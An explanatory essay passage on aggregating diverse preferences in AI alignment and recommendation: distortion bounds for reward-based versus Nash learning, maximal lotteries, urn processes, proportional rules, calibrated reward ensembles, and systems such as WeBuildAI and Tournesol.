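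Mistakes make finite guarantees possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that every user has the same β. They prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many items, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Their proof uses a population much like the one with the chess lecture, but with a great many equally mediocre films. Every comparison is a coin flip, so a rule can only guess which item is the special one, and it will nearly always guess wrong. If users make several comparisons each, a rule might find the special item from patterns in each person's answers. The bound still applies to any rule that gives an item which loses to all the others no more than an equal share of the probability, as the Borda count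 does.

The formula measures how much the logistic curve bends. When a user is nearly indifferent between two items, the chance of choosing the better one rises by β/4 per unit of difference in value. As that difference grows from 0 to 1, the chance rises by σ(β) − ½ in total. D(β) is the first number divided by the second, so at a β of 4.6 a weak preference counts up to 2.34 times as much per unit of value as the strongest possible one.

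Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims for a maximal lottery (a probability distribution over items that no other distribution beats on average), achieves this bound exactly. Reward-based training, which fits a single Bradley-Terry score and then maximises it, does worse. Its distortion is at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, or twice the best possible guarantee. The formulas give these values:

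| Chance of choosing a worthless video over a perfect one | β | Nash learning (the best possible guarantee) | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | between 1.55 and 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | between 5.15 and 11.97 |

The proofs explain the gap between the two methods. A maximal lottery at least ties with every item, including the best one. If its welfare is lower than the best item's, it can tie only because the curve bends, which limits the loss to a single factor of D(β). The Borda winner may lose to the best item head-to-head, so its proof compares each of them with the average item, and each comparison can contribute a factor of D(β).

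The guarantees get worse as users become more careful, because perfectly consistent answers contain no information about how strongly users feel. But when users answer carelessly, a platform needs many more answers to estimate each win rate.

### When the new policy must stay close to the old one

When chatbot developers train a new policy to maximise a learned score, they usually penalise it for departing from an existing policy. They measure the departure by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large if the new policy often chooses things the old one almost never chose. A recommender team might do the same to avoid sudden changes. Gölz and colleagues show that with this penalty, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in β.

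Suppose 96% of users value a hit song at 1, a gardening video at 0.2 and a poker video at 0. The other 4% value the poker video at 1 and the rest at 0. Average welfare is then 0.192 for the gardening video and 0.04 for the poker video. Suppose also that almost every comparison the platform collects is against the hit. With β at 4.6, the poker video beats the hit 4.9% of the time and the gardening video beats it 4.4% of the time, so the poker video gets the higher score despite its lower average welfare.

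This does no harm as long as the platform can recommend the hit. But suppose the old policy almost never showed the hit and split its recommendations equally between the other two videos. The penalty then prevents the new policy from showing the hit often. If the penalty is otherwise weak, the new policy shows the poker video to nearly everybody, and users get about a fifth of the welfare that the gardening video would have given them. In a direct comparison, the gardening video would have beaten the poker video 69% of the time.

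Nash learning's guarantee of D(β) holds with or without the penalty, and for any way of choosing the pairs. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can be unlimited at any β if the platform doesn't draw the two items in each pair independently. They see a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' comparisons, because it deliberately collects more comparisons of new and highly ranked models.

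*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), a later paper with one author in common, is more favourable to reward-based training. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the items that people compared and the items that the old policy chose. It studies a version of the training that limits how extreme the learned scores can be. Without a mismatch, the distortion of this version is at most proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the distortion grows roughly as β times B in a representative range of penalty strengths, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often an item was compared and how often the old policy chose it. A platform can therefore reduce its risk by asking people to compare the kinds of item that it already recommends.

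### Why typical losses may be smaller

Distortion describes a method's worst case over all possible populations. To get close to that limit, a few users must care enormously about something that everyone else mildly opposes, and the two effects must cancel almost exactly. Many populations are nothing like this. With β at 4.6, reward-based training picks the better video in both versions of the three-video example, so no welfare is lost. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, diverse preferences alone don't usually make reward-based training break down, though this is a theoretical result and not a measurement of real users' welfare.

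A ratio can also make a small loss look large. The chess lecture is 2.3 times as good as the travel film, but choosing the film lowers average welfare by only 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. If chess enthusiasts made up 40% of users and the videos still tied, average welfare would be 0.40 for the lecture and about 0.20 for the film. The ratio would fall to about 2, but the loss would rise to about 0.20.

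The guarantees may also be too optimistic, because they rely on users making mistakes in exactly the way the model describes. If people choose wrongly because a thumbnail misled them, their mistakes reveal little about how strongly they prefer one item to another.

### What richer questions add

A platform can learn more by choosing its questions more carefully. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study users who always choose the item they value more. Each user's value for an item is a weighted sum of the item's features, and the list of weights, θᵤ, has length 1 for every user. The platform can find a pair of items whose features differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per user is enough to find the item with the highest average welfare.

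Suppose the platform picks a random direction q, shows the user two items whose features differ by q, and records +q if they prefer the first and −q if they prefer the second. Over many random directions, a user's average record points along θᵤ, and its length is the same for every user. The average over all users is therefore proportional to the mean of their weights, which determines how the items rank by average welfare. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility because the assumption that every θᵤ has length 1 supplies the information about intensity that the comparisons lack.

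One comparison per user still doesn't show how unequally an item benefits users. In one population, half the users might want long, funny videos and half short, serious ones. In another, half might want long, serious videos and half short, funny ones. If everyone cares equally about length and jokes, any single question splits both populations 50–50. Yet a long, funny video delights half of the first population and annoys the other half, while everyone in the second finds it middling. Asking each user about both length and jokes would distinguish the two populations. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single graded question, which people answer only if their preference is strong, is also enough. A platform that knew this distribution could choose items that are good on average without being terrible for anyone.

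Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three items. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't show whether people who like one item also tend to like another, but that best-of-three choices can. Suppose users split evenly between any two of three videos, which are two football clips and a cooking video. The cooking video will be the favourite of a third of users if their tastes for the three are unrelated, but of half if everyone values the two clips equally.

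A question with only two answers also forces people who have no preference to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in such data comes from lasting differences between people, from these forced choices, or from both. Allowing the answer "about the same" would help separate these two causes.

Platforms could also record how long people take to answer. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one of the options. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is strong, so quick answers suggest strong feelings. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method for recovering the population's average preference from these times, even if the platform doesn't know who gave which answer. The method assumes that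 the boundary is the same for everyone, so a slow reader could look like somebody who doesn't care much. Recording the times would be easy, but the standard datasets for training language models don't include them.

Finally, a platform can combine comparisons with ratings. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose score they estimate along with the real items' scores. They tested this in simulations with 100 items and a judge whose total effort was fixed. When ratings and comparisons took the same effort and every item mattered equally, mixing them did not help, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

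The researchers then changed the test to make it more like recommendation. Each comparison now used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, the accuracy measure gave more weight to the best items, and a few items were far better than the rest. The method collected ratings first and used them to concentrate the comparisons on promising items. Mixing the two now worked best, because ratings quickly identified the good items and comparisons then put the best of them in order. In the clearest case, where the items also belonged to five known groups, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either type of question alone to over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

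That case used a budget of 100,000 units, enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that real users are unlikely to rate the same item repeatedly. The simulation also has only one set of true scores, so it shows how to measure one person's values more efficiently, but not how to add them to another person's.

### Can anyone compare strength of feeling between people?

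Some economists have argued that a sum of different people's satisfaction has no scientific meaning. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that we can observe which of two things a person prefers, but that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Kenneth Arrow took a similar view, which is partly why his theorem deals only with rankings.

In the keen majority example, the 49 users value A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 0.05. If we multiply those values by ten, each of these users still ranks the videos the same way and would accept the same gambles between them. But B's average welfare rises from 0.10 to 0.54, above A's 0.51. If Robbins was right, there is no fact about which set of numbers is correct, and so no fact about which video has the higher average welfare.

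Noisy choices reveal only the product of β and a difference in value, so a user who feels strongly looks the same as one who chooses carefully. Gölz and colleagues can separate the two because they assume everyone has the same β. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and the response-time method assumes a common boundary. Best-of-three choices still record only order, so any conclusion about strength of preference must come from the model's other assumptions. Comparing users' ratings requires them to use the scale in the same way, which Ana and Ben did not.

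There are respectable replies to Robbins. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people constantly make these comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and that they have some basis for doing so because people are psychologically similar. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that rough comparisons are often enough. We can say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost without measuring exactly how their feelings compare. Similarly, a platform could check whether its choice changes when it gives one group's values half or twice as much weight. If the majority's preference is mild, B stays ahead of A even when each of the 49 counts for only a quarter as much as each of the 51. If the majority's preference is keen, A stays ahead until each of the 49 counts for more than nine times as much as each of the 51.

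A platform that shows everyone the same ranking can't avoid the issue by refusing to compare people. Everybody agrees that B is better than C, but any choice between A and B favours one group over the other. The platform can instead justify weighting people equally, by putting everyone's values on the same scale, as a matter of fairness. Elections give each voter one vote because citizens are entitled to an equal say, whether or not they feel equally strongly. Equal weighting can be a good decision even if some users care more than others, but the resulting average measures welfare only to the extent that users care equally.

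## What can be used in place of a single fitted score?

A fitted score always puts items in an order, even when the majority's preferences don't form one. Suppose 100 users compare a comedy sketch, a documentary and a concert, and each user has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Comedy | Documentary | Concert |
| 35 | Documentary | Concert | Comedy |
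| 25 | Concert | Comedy | Documentary |

The comedy beats the documentary by 65 votes to 35, the documentary beats the concert by 75 to 25, and the concert beats the comedy by 60 to 40. This is a majority cycle, so no single score can agree with all three majorities, because a score puts the items in one order from highest to lowest. The Bradley-Terry model puts the documentary first because it has the highest Borda score. The model also predicts that the documentary would beat the comedy 52% of the time, although it won only 35% of those votes.

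Real elections often have a Condorcet winner, as Brandl and Brandt (2021) note in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*. But platforms have far more items than elections have candidates. If everyone ranked items at random, a large population would have no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three items, and almost always with a huge number. Real tastes are much more orderly, so these figures only illustrate why cycles have more chances to occur in a bigger catalogue.

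### Maximal lotteries

When no item beats all the others, a platform can choose at random. It then needs a principle for setting the probabilities. Write m(i, j) = p(i, j) − p(j, i) for the majority margin of i over j. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities xᵢ such that, for every other set of probabilities yⱼ,

Σ xᵢ yⱼ m(i, j) ≥ 0

If we draw one item from the lottery and one from any rival lottery, users on average prefer the first item at least as often as the second. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

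The lottery is the solution to a two-player zero-sum game. Each player secretly picks a video, and the player whose video loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. As in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who always picks the same video from the cycle, but a player who picks at random with the lottery's probabilities never loses on average.

To find the lottery, we choose probabilities that give every video an average margin of zero against it. The comedy has a margin of 0.30 over the documentary and −0.20 against the concert, so we need 0.30 × x(documentary) = 0.20 × x(concert), where x is a video's probability in the lottery. For the documentary, we need 0.50 × x(concert) = 0.30 × x(comedy). The solution is 50% for the comedy, 20% for the documentary and 30% for the concert. If the three groups were the same size, each video would get a third.

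In the three-video example, A has a margin of 0.02 over both B and C. Any lottery that gives B or C some probability loses to A on average, so the maximal lottery shows A every time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always shows it. Adding an exact duplicate of an item doesn't change the other items' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original.

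The rule has some odd features. As with the Copeland rule, two votes can decide the result. If two of the 51 users changed sides, all the probability would move from A to B. An item can also lose probability by becoming more popular. Suppose five of the 35 documentary fans in the cycle move the comedy from third place to second. Its probability rises from 50% to 56%. If they then move it to first place, its probability falls back to 50%. The comedy now beats the documentary by more, so the documentary becomes a worse choice against the concert, and the concert, which beats the comedy, gains probability.

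### Nash learning from human feedback

For a short list of items, a computer can solve the game directly. A chatbot has too many possible answers for that, so in 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training a policy to play it. They called the method Nash learning from human feedback, after the game theorist John Nash. A policy π is a rule that gives each item a probability in each context, such as a user's recent history. Let P(π beats π′) be the chance that a random user prefers the item π picks to the item π′ picks. The method looks for

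π* = the policy that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

π* is the maximal lottery when there is a single context, a finite list of items and no penalty for departing from an older policy. In practice, developers approximate it through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself and training makes the winning choices more likely. This method achieves the best possible distortion guarantee when each user makes one comparison.

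The method still needs a fitted model, but the model takes two items at once and predicts which one people prefer, so it can represent a cycle. This requires estimating more numbers, one for every pair of items instead of one for every item.

### Finding the lottery with an urn

Brandl and Brandt found a way to approximate a maximal lottery without computing any margins. They start with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an item. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, says which item they prefer, relabels the other ball with that item, and puts both balls back. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, one random ball is instead relabelled with a random item.

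If xᵢ is the share of balls labelled i and there are d items, the expected change per round in the number of those balls is

2(1 − r) xᵢ Σⱼ m(i, j) xⱼ + r(1/d − xᵢ)

The first term is positive when item i beats the urn's current contents on average. At a maximal lottery, every item with a positive share breaks even, so this term is zero and causes no drift in the urn.

If the urn held equal numbers of balls for each item and nobody relabelled any, items would win rounds in proportion to their Borda scores. Relabelling changes how often each item faces each opponent. In the three-video example, B starts with an advantage because it always beats C, but C's balls soon become rare. B then competes mainly with A, and loses narrowly.

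Without mutation, chance would eventually remove every label but one, and a lost item could never return. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the mutation rate is low enough, and the urn is large enough for that rate, the urn's contents are close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds. In one of their simulations, two-thirds of 900 voters preferred one item to each of its two rivals. From round 177 onwards, that item held at least 90% of the urn's 50 balls in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had answered by round 177. Their simulation of a cycle used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. Narrow majorities like A's also need larger urns, because chance can easily outweigh a small margin.

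An urn process suits a platform where users join, leave or change their minds, because it moves towards the lottery for their current preferences. Its main drawback is that people must keep comparing items, including some that almost nobody likes.

### Adaptive Preference Aggregation

A recommender would need a separate urn for every kind of user. Heymann (2025), a researcher at the advertising company Criteo, replaces them with a neural network in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems*, a paper for a workshop at the RecSys conference. The network takes in a numerical description of a user, φ(u), and outputs a number of balls for each item. Each training step works like this:

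1. Draw a user, and have the network compute that user's urn, n.
2. Draw two items with probabilities proportional to their numbers of balls, and ask the user which they prefer.
3. Set a target urn, n_new, with one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser.
4. Adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce ‖f_θ(φ(u)) − n_new‖², the squared distance between its output and the target.

If the urn holds 50 comedy balls, 20 documentary balls and 30 concert balls, and the user prefers the comedy to the concert, the target is 51 comedy, 20 documentary and 29 concert balls. The network's output moves part of the way towards this target. Since all users share the network's parameters, one user's answer also changes the urns of users with similar descriptions. For the mutation step, the algorithm occasionally sets a target that replaces a ball drawn from the urn with one for an item chosen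 uniformly at random.

Heymann tested this on artificial users and items, represented as points in space, where each user prefers the nearer of two items. The network's only information about a user was which of two groups they belonged to. In one group, users were positioned so that a reward model wouldn't choose the item most of them preferred. After training, the network's output matched the maximal lotteries for both groups.

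Heymann's *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025), a longer paper on the same algorithm, addresses cyclic preferences, which can make the network's output keep oscillating even though its average over time settles. Heymann therefore trains a second network to predict the probabilities the first one gave over the course of training, which averages out the swings.

The paper compares this second network with maximal lotteries computed exactly for each cell of a grid of users. The network wins 50% of the time, the best possible result, because nothing beats a maximal lottery on average. Against Borda winners, it wins between 62% and 78% of the time in five tests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm is designed to maximise head-to-head wins and the results don't measure how much users value what they get. The table of results also describes only the lotteries as adapted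 to the user, so personalisation may explain part of the advantage over Borda.

Heymann acknowledges that the experiments don't establish when the method works, how many comparisons it needs or whether it works at scale, and that they make little use of collaborative filtering, the standard technique of using a person's taste in some items to predict their taste in others. Heymann also notes that companies usually judge recommenders by short-term engagement, which a maximal lottery may not improve. In addition, the network needs one output for every item, so a platform with millions of videos would have to shorten the list first.

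### Giving each group its share

In the three-video example, a maximal lottery gives 49 users their last choice every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and want an item's probability to reflect wᵢ, the share of users who rank it first. The simplest way to achieve this is to pick a random user and show that user's favourite, a rule called random dictatorship.

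However, pairwise comparisons don't reveal the wᵢ. Suppose a third of users rank three items in the order 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. In another population, two-thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and the rest rank them 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two-thirds prefer item 1 to item 2, item 1 to item 3, and item 2 to item 3. Yet item 2 is the favourite of a third of the first population and nobody in the second.

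Comparisons do put a ceiling on each share. Anybody whose favourite is i prefers it to every rival, so wᵢ can't be higher than i's worst result:

cᵢ = minⱼ p(i, j)

Kim and colleagues' rule gives each item a probability of cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ, where cᵢ is the item's ceiling. In the three-video example, the ceilings are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C, so A gets 51% and B gets 49%. In the cycle, the ceilings are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In both cases, the probabilities match the group sizes exactly.

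In general, the ceilings add up to more than 1, and the match is imperfect. The rule always gives item i at least wᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ, and a platform can compute Σⱼ cⱼ from its data. But if every pair of M items splits 50–50, no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of a proportional share.

They prove that the rule meets four requirements:

- Monotonicity: moving an item up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
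- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers i to j, then i gets at least as much probability as j.
- Population-proportional alignment: every item gets at least some fixed fraction of its wᵢ, where the fraction may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by lying about its preferences, a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

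The last bound is loose, because it allows a group of 20% to reach 60%. But neither the Borda winner nor the maximal lottery meets the third or fourth requirement at all.

No rule can both satisfy proportionality and always choose the Condorcet winner. When two items split the vote 51–49, always choosing the Condorcet winner means giving the majority's item a probability of 1, which proportionality rules out. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that makes an item's probability proportional to cᵢ exp(κcᵢ). Raising κ from zero shifts probability towards the item with the highest ceiling. In the three-video example, raising κ from 0 to 100 increases A's probability from 51% to 88%.

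They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating site, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate below is how often a random person would prefer the method's pick to a film drawn uniformly at random. The proportionality level is the method's probability of picking a film divided by the share of people who rank that film first, taken for the film where this ratio is smallest.

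| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional rule, κ = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional rule, very large κ | 0.778 | 0 |

Every film's fans got at least 49% of their proportional share, but the win rate fell most of the way to 0.5, which is what random picks would score. The rule also uses only first choices, so it treats someone who can barely stand their second choice the same as someone who likes it almost as much as their first.

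### A few scores instead of one

Another approach is to use several scores instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of items, the total weight of the models that prefer i to j equals p(i, j). The error is the average squared difference between that total weight and p(i, j).

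Two models are enough for the three-video example. One ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.51, and the other ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.49. Three models are enough for the cycle. Each model has a consistent order, and the cycle appears only when we add up their weights.

The ensemble doesn't have to grow with the population. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen users and weight them equally, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 users, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single list of items with every p(i, j) known, so the researchers build an ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first model to the shares of people who preferred each item, fit the next to the remaining errors, choose new weights, and repeat.

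The method trains on vote shares, so it doesn't work with data reduced to majority verdicts. The researchers used four datasets of chatbot answers and summaries with several judgements per pair. The judgements came from people in three datasets and from automated scores in the fourth. Ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error on new prompts than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

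A single ranking is a weak baseline, though, because it can only predict 100–0 or 0–100. If people split 70–30, its squared error is at least 0.09. A Bradley-Terry model can predict the 70–30 split with one score per item. The ensemble's real advantage is that it provides several different policies.

Those policies needn't correspond to real groups. The same ensemble would be perfectly calibrated for both of the populations that Kim and colleagues' rule can't distinguish. If its models ranked the items 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, none would rank item 2 first, even if a third of users did. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching users' pairwise preferences doesn't guarantee matching their first choices, and that learning first choices would require richer questions.

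A platform could use an ensemble in three ways. It could show the top item from each model side by side, let users choose which model ranks their feed, or pick a model at random according to the ensemble's weights. The researchers suggest random selection for recommendation engines, among other uses. They also warn that reflecting the population's views isn't always appropriate on highly contested or sensitive subjects.

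### What randomising costs users

The table uses the three-video example, with users who never make mistakes, and the two sets of values from the previous section. In the mild set, the majority is nearly indifferent between A and B, and in the keen set it much prefers A. The last row is for a platform that has learned which group each user belongs to.

| Method | What users see | Average welfare, mild majority | Average welfare, keen majority |
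|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | B | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Proportional rule, or a random model from the ensemble | A 51% of the time, B 49% | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Separate objective for each group | A for the 51, B for the 49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The proportional rule gives neither the best nor the worst result in either column. On average, 50% of users see their favourite, compared with 51% if everyone gets A. But the chances of seeing a favourite are split more evenly between the two groups, at 51% and 49% instead of 100% and 0%.

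Whether the proportional rule is an improvement depends partly on how often people use the platform. Over hundreds of recommendations, it gives everyone a fairly steady mixture. Someone who visits once gets a random pick, and may reasonably object that the platform had a video most people preferred and didn't show it. Random results are also hard to explain to a creator whose video did well yesterday and badly today. Another drawback is that members of a large majority get some recommendations meant for tastes they don't share.

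A feed that shows several videos reduces the conflict. If the platform shows A and B together, everyone can watch their favourite, and the groups compete only over which video comes first. A platform can also turn a lottery's probabilities into shares of a feed, so nobody's experience depends on a single draw. None of the three proposals was tested on people using a live feed. Heymann simulated users, and the other two teams used recorded or generated judgements. How much people dislike this kind of variety is therefore an open question.

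### A separate objective for each group or user

The option in the last row of the table is better than any compromise when one person's feed has little effect on anyone else and the platform knows what that person wants. In that case, there is no good reason to give them an average of other people's tastes. Music and cooking videos are plausible examples.

However, the platform has to guess each user's group accurately. Suppose its guesses are equally accurate for both groups. With a mild majority, acting on them gives higher average welfare than showing everyone B only if more than 91% of the guesses are right. With a keen majority, acting on them beats showing everyone A only if more than 90% are right. A platform that is less sure should personalise for the users it is confident about and show the rest a compromise.

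Developers can learn separate objectives for groups or for individuals. For groups, they can sort people by demographics or past answers and fit a reward model to each group. Few people answer enough questions to train a whole model, so methods for individuals describe each user's reward function with a few numbers, such as weights on components that all users share. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, a handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate these numbers.

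Fitting a separate model to each group of people is crude, because members of a group can still disagree sharply and the same person may want different things in different contexts. Models of smaller groups match their members' preferences more closely, but each has less data to learn from.

A different objection to fully individual objectives is that people may see only what confirms their existing views. The paper on calibrated ensembles raises this concern, along with the risk of reinforcing biases and increasing polarisation, as one reason to keep the number of models small, but doesn't measure it. The concern applies much more to news and politics than to cooking. A single objective for everyone can also narrow what people see, because the minority's favourites may never appear.

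Some decisions can't be made separately for each user. A list of trending videos is the same for everyone, and a video that spreads a dangerous rumour affects people who never watch it.

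## How can each person's preferences be learned first and combined afterwards?

A platform that needs one score for everyone can still learn each person's preferences before combining them. It fits a separate model to each person's comparisons and then applies an aggregation rule to the models, rather than fitting one model to the pooled comparisons.

Fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers can give a different result from fitting a model to each person and then combining them when some people answer more questions than others. Suppose 60 people prefer history lectures to gadget reviews, and 40 prefer the reviews. Each of the 60 answers ten questions comparing a lecture with a review, and each of the 40 answers twenty. The pooled data then contain 600 answers in favour of lectures and 800 in favour of reviews, so the pooled model ranks reviews higher. If each person has their own model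 and each model gets one vote, lectures win by 60 to 40.

Separate models also let designers choose the aggregation rule, instead of getting roughly the Borda count by default, and limit how far any one person can move the result. The drawback, as with separate objectives for each user, is that most people answer few questions.

### Two early systems

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each question offers two outcomes that kill different people or animals. The data cover 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, such as how many female doctors or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They then fitted a model to each voter:

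P(voter u prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵤ · (x − z))

Here x and z are the feature lists of the two outcomes, βᵤ is the voter's list of weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The researchers averaged the weights over all voters, and their system picks the outcome that scores highest under that average. Because the models are linear, this is also the outcome with the highest average value across the voters' models.

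They proved that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. If all the rankings come from one model of this type, the highest-scoring outcome wins, or at least ties, under Borda, Copeland and any other rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up. But the theorem applies only after the averaging, when the remaining variation is noise around a single set of values. The users in the three-video example differ by more than noise, and Borda and Copeland disagree in that case.

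To see how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared it with a Borda count over rankings sampled from individual voters' models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. This suggests that averaging loses little, but it doesn't show that the individual models are accurate. Voters gave about 14 answers each, too few to determine the 23 weights in each model. In a simulation with only ten features, the fitted models led to the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

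There is also an objection to using such data at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, who helped to run the Moral Machine experiment, had said its purpose was purely descriptive. People's choices in a quick online exercise don't by themselves show what a car should do.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with far fewer people and asked much more of each. They built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. The participants were staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteer drivers, and each answered 40 to 50 comparisons between possible recipients described by eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them decided the model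 trained on their comparisons represented them better. For each new donation, 23 individual models rank the recipients, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher makes the final choice from the top twelve.

Nearly all participants wanted some groups to count for more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff models and six donor models, each staff member had about eight times as many votes as each donor.

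The researchers replayed 1,760 past donations through the system. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all, fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 with the system. The median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This was a simulation, so the results don't include any problems that might have come up in real deliveries.

How the researchers asked for people's views affected the answers. One staff member wrote a scoring rule that favoured poor areas, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time, because making them reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons, saying it reflected what mattered most in practice. Another participant's comparison model predicted 90% of his answers, while his own rule predicted only 76%, but he rejected the model because he thought policy should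 follow from principles.

### Tournesol and its voters

Both projects worked with a fixed set of answers or participants. Tournesol, a platform for rating YouTube videos, lets anyone join, so it also has to deal with fake accounts. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher and science YouTuber, developed it with friends, and they founded a nonprofit to support it in April 2021, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. Contributors pick two videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. Their answers are stated preferences about what other people should see, which can differ from what they like to watch themselves. For example, someone might recommend a lecture on climate policy more widely than a comedy they enjoy.

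*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. The software sets a trust level for each account, assigns voting rights, fits a model to each contributor, puts the models on a common scale, combines them, and converts the results into scores for display.

Trust starts with email addresses. Tournesol fully trusts an account with an address at a domain where nobody can easily create many accounts, such as who.int, but not one at a public email provider. Contributors can also vouch for each other. If P(v) is 1 for an account with a trusted address and 0 for any other, the trust in account v is

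T(v) = min{1, P(v) + 0.8 Σᵤ T(u) / (5 + kᵤ)}

where the sum covers everyone who vouches for v, and kᵤ is the number of accounts that u vouches for. A fully trusted person who vouches for one friend gives that friend a trust of 0.8/6, or about 0.13, so a newcomer needs eight such vouchers to reach full trust. The 5 in the formula means that vouching for a second friend costs the first one little. If the same person vouches for a thousand fake accounts, those accounts directly receive less than 0.8 between them. The fake accounts can then vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches can never add more than four times that person's own trust to the whole system.

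Tournesol sets a contributor's voting rights separately for each video. A fully trusted contributor gets one vote on each video they have compared, or half a vote if they keep their judgement private, since outsiders can't check private data. Contributors asked Tournesol to count untrusted accounts too, so the software tops up their votes, but the total top-up on a video can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If ten fully trusted people have publicly judged a video, the top-up can be at most 3 votes. Two newcomers with no trust would then get a full vote each, but a thousand fake accounts would get only 0.003 of a vote each.

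### From slider positions to scores

For each contributor, Solidago fits a generalised Bradley-Terry model, which uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Let r be the slider position on a scale from −10 to 10, with positive values meaning that the contributor prefers video i to video j. If the contributor's scores for the videos are θᵢ and θⱼ, the probability density of each position is proportional to

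exp(r(θᵢ − θⱼ)/10)

If the slider had only two positions, −10 and 10, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with scores half as large. To fit the scores, the software minimises

Σ [ln(sinh(θᵢ − θⱼ)/(θᵢ − θⱼ)) − r(θᵢ − θⱼ)/10] + 0.01 Σ θᵢ²

where the first sum covers the contributor's comparisons and the second covers the videos in them. The logarithm comes from the requirement that the probabilities of all slider positions add up to 1, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The last term is the usual penalty on extreme scores.

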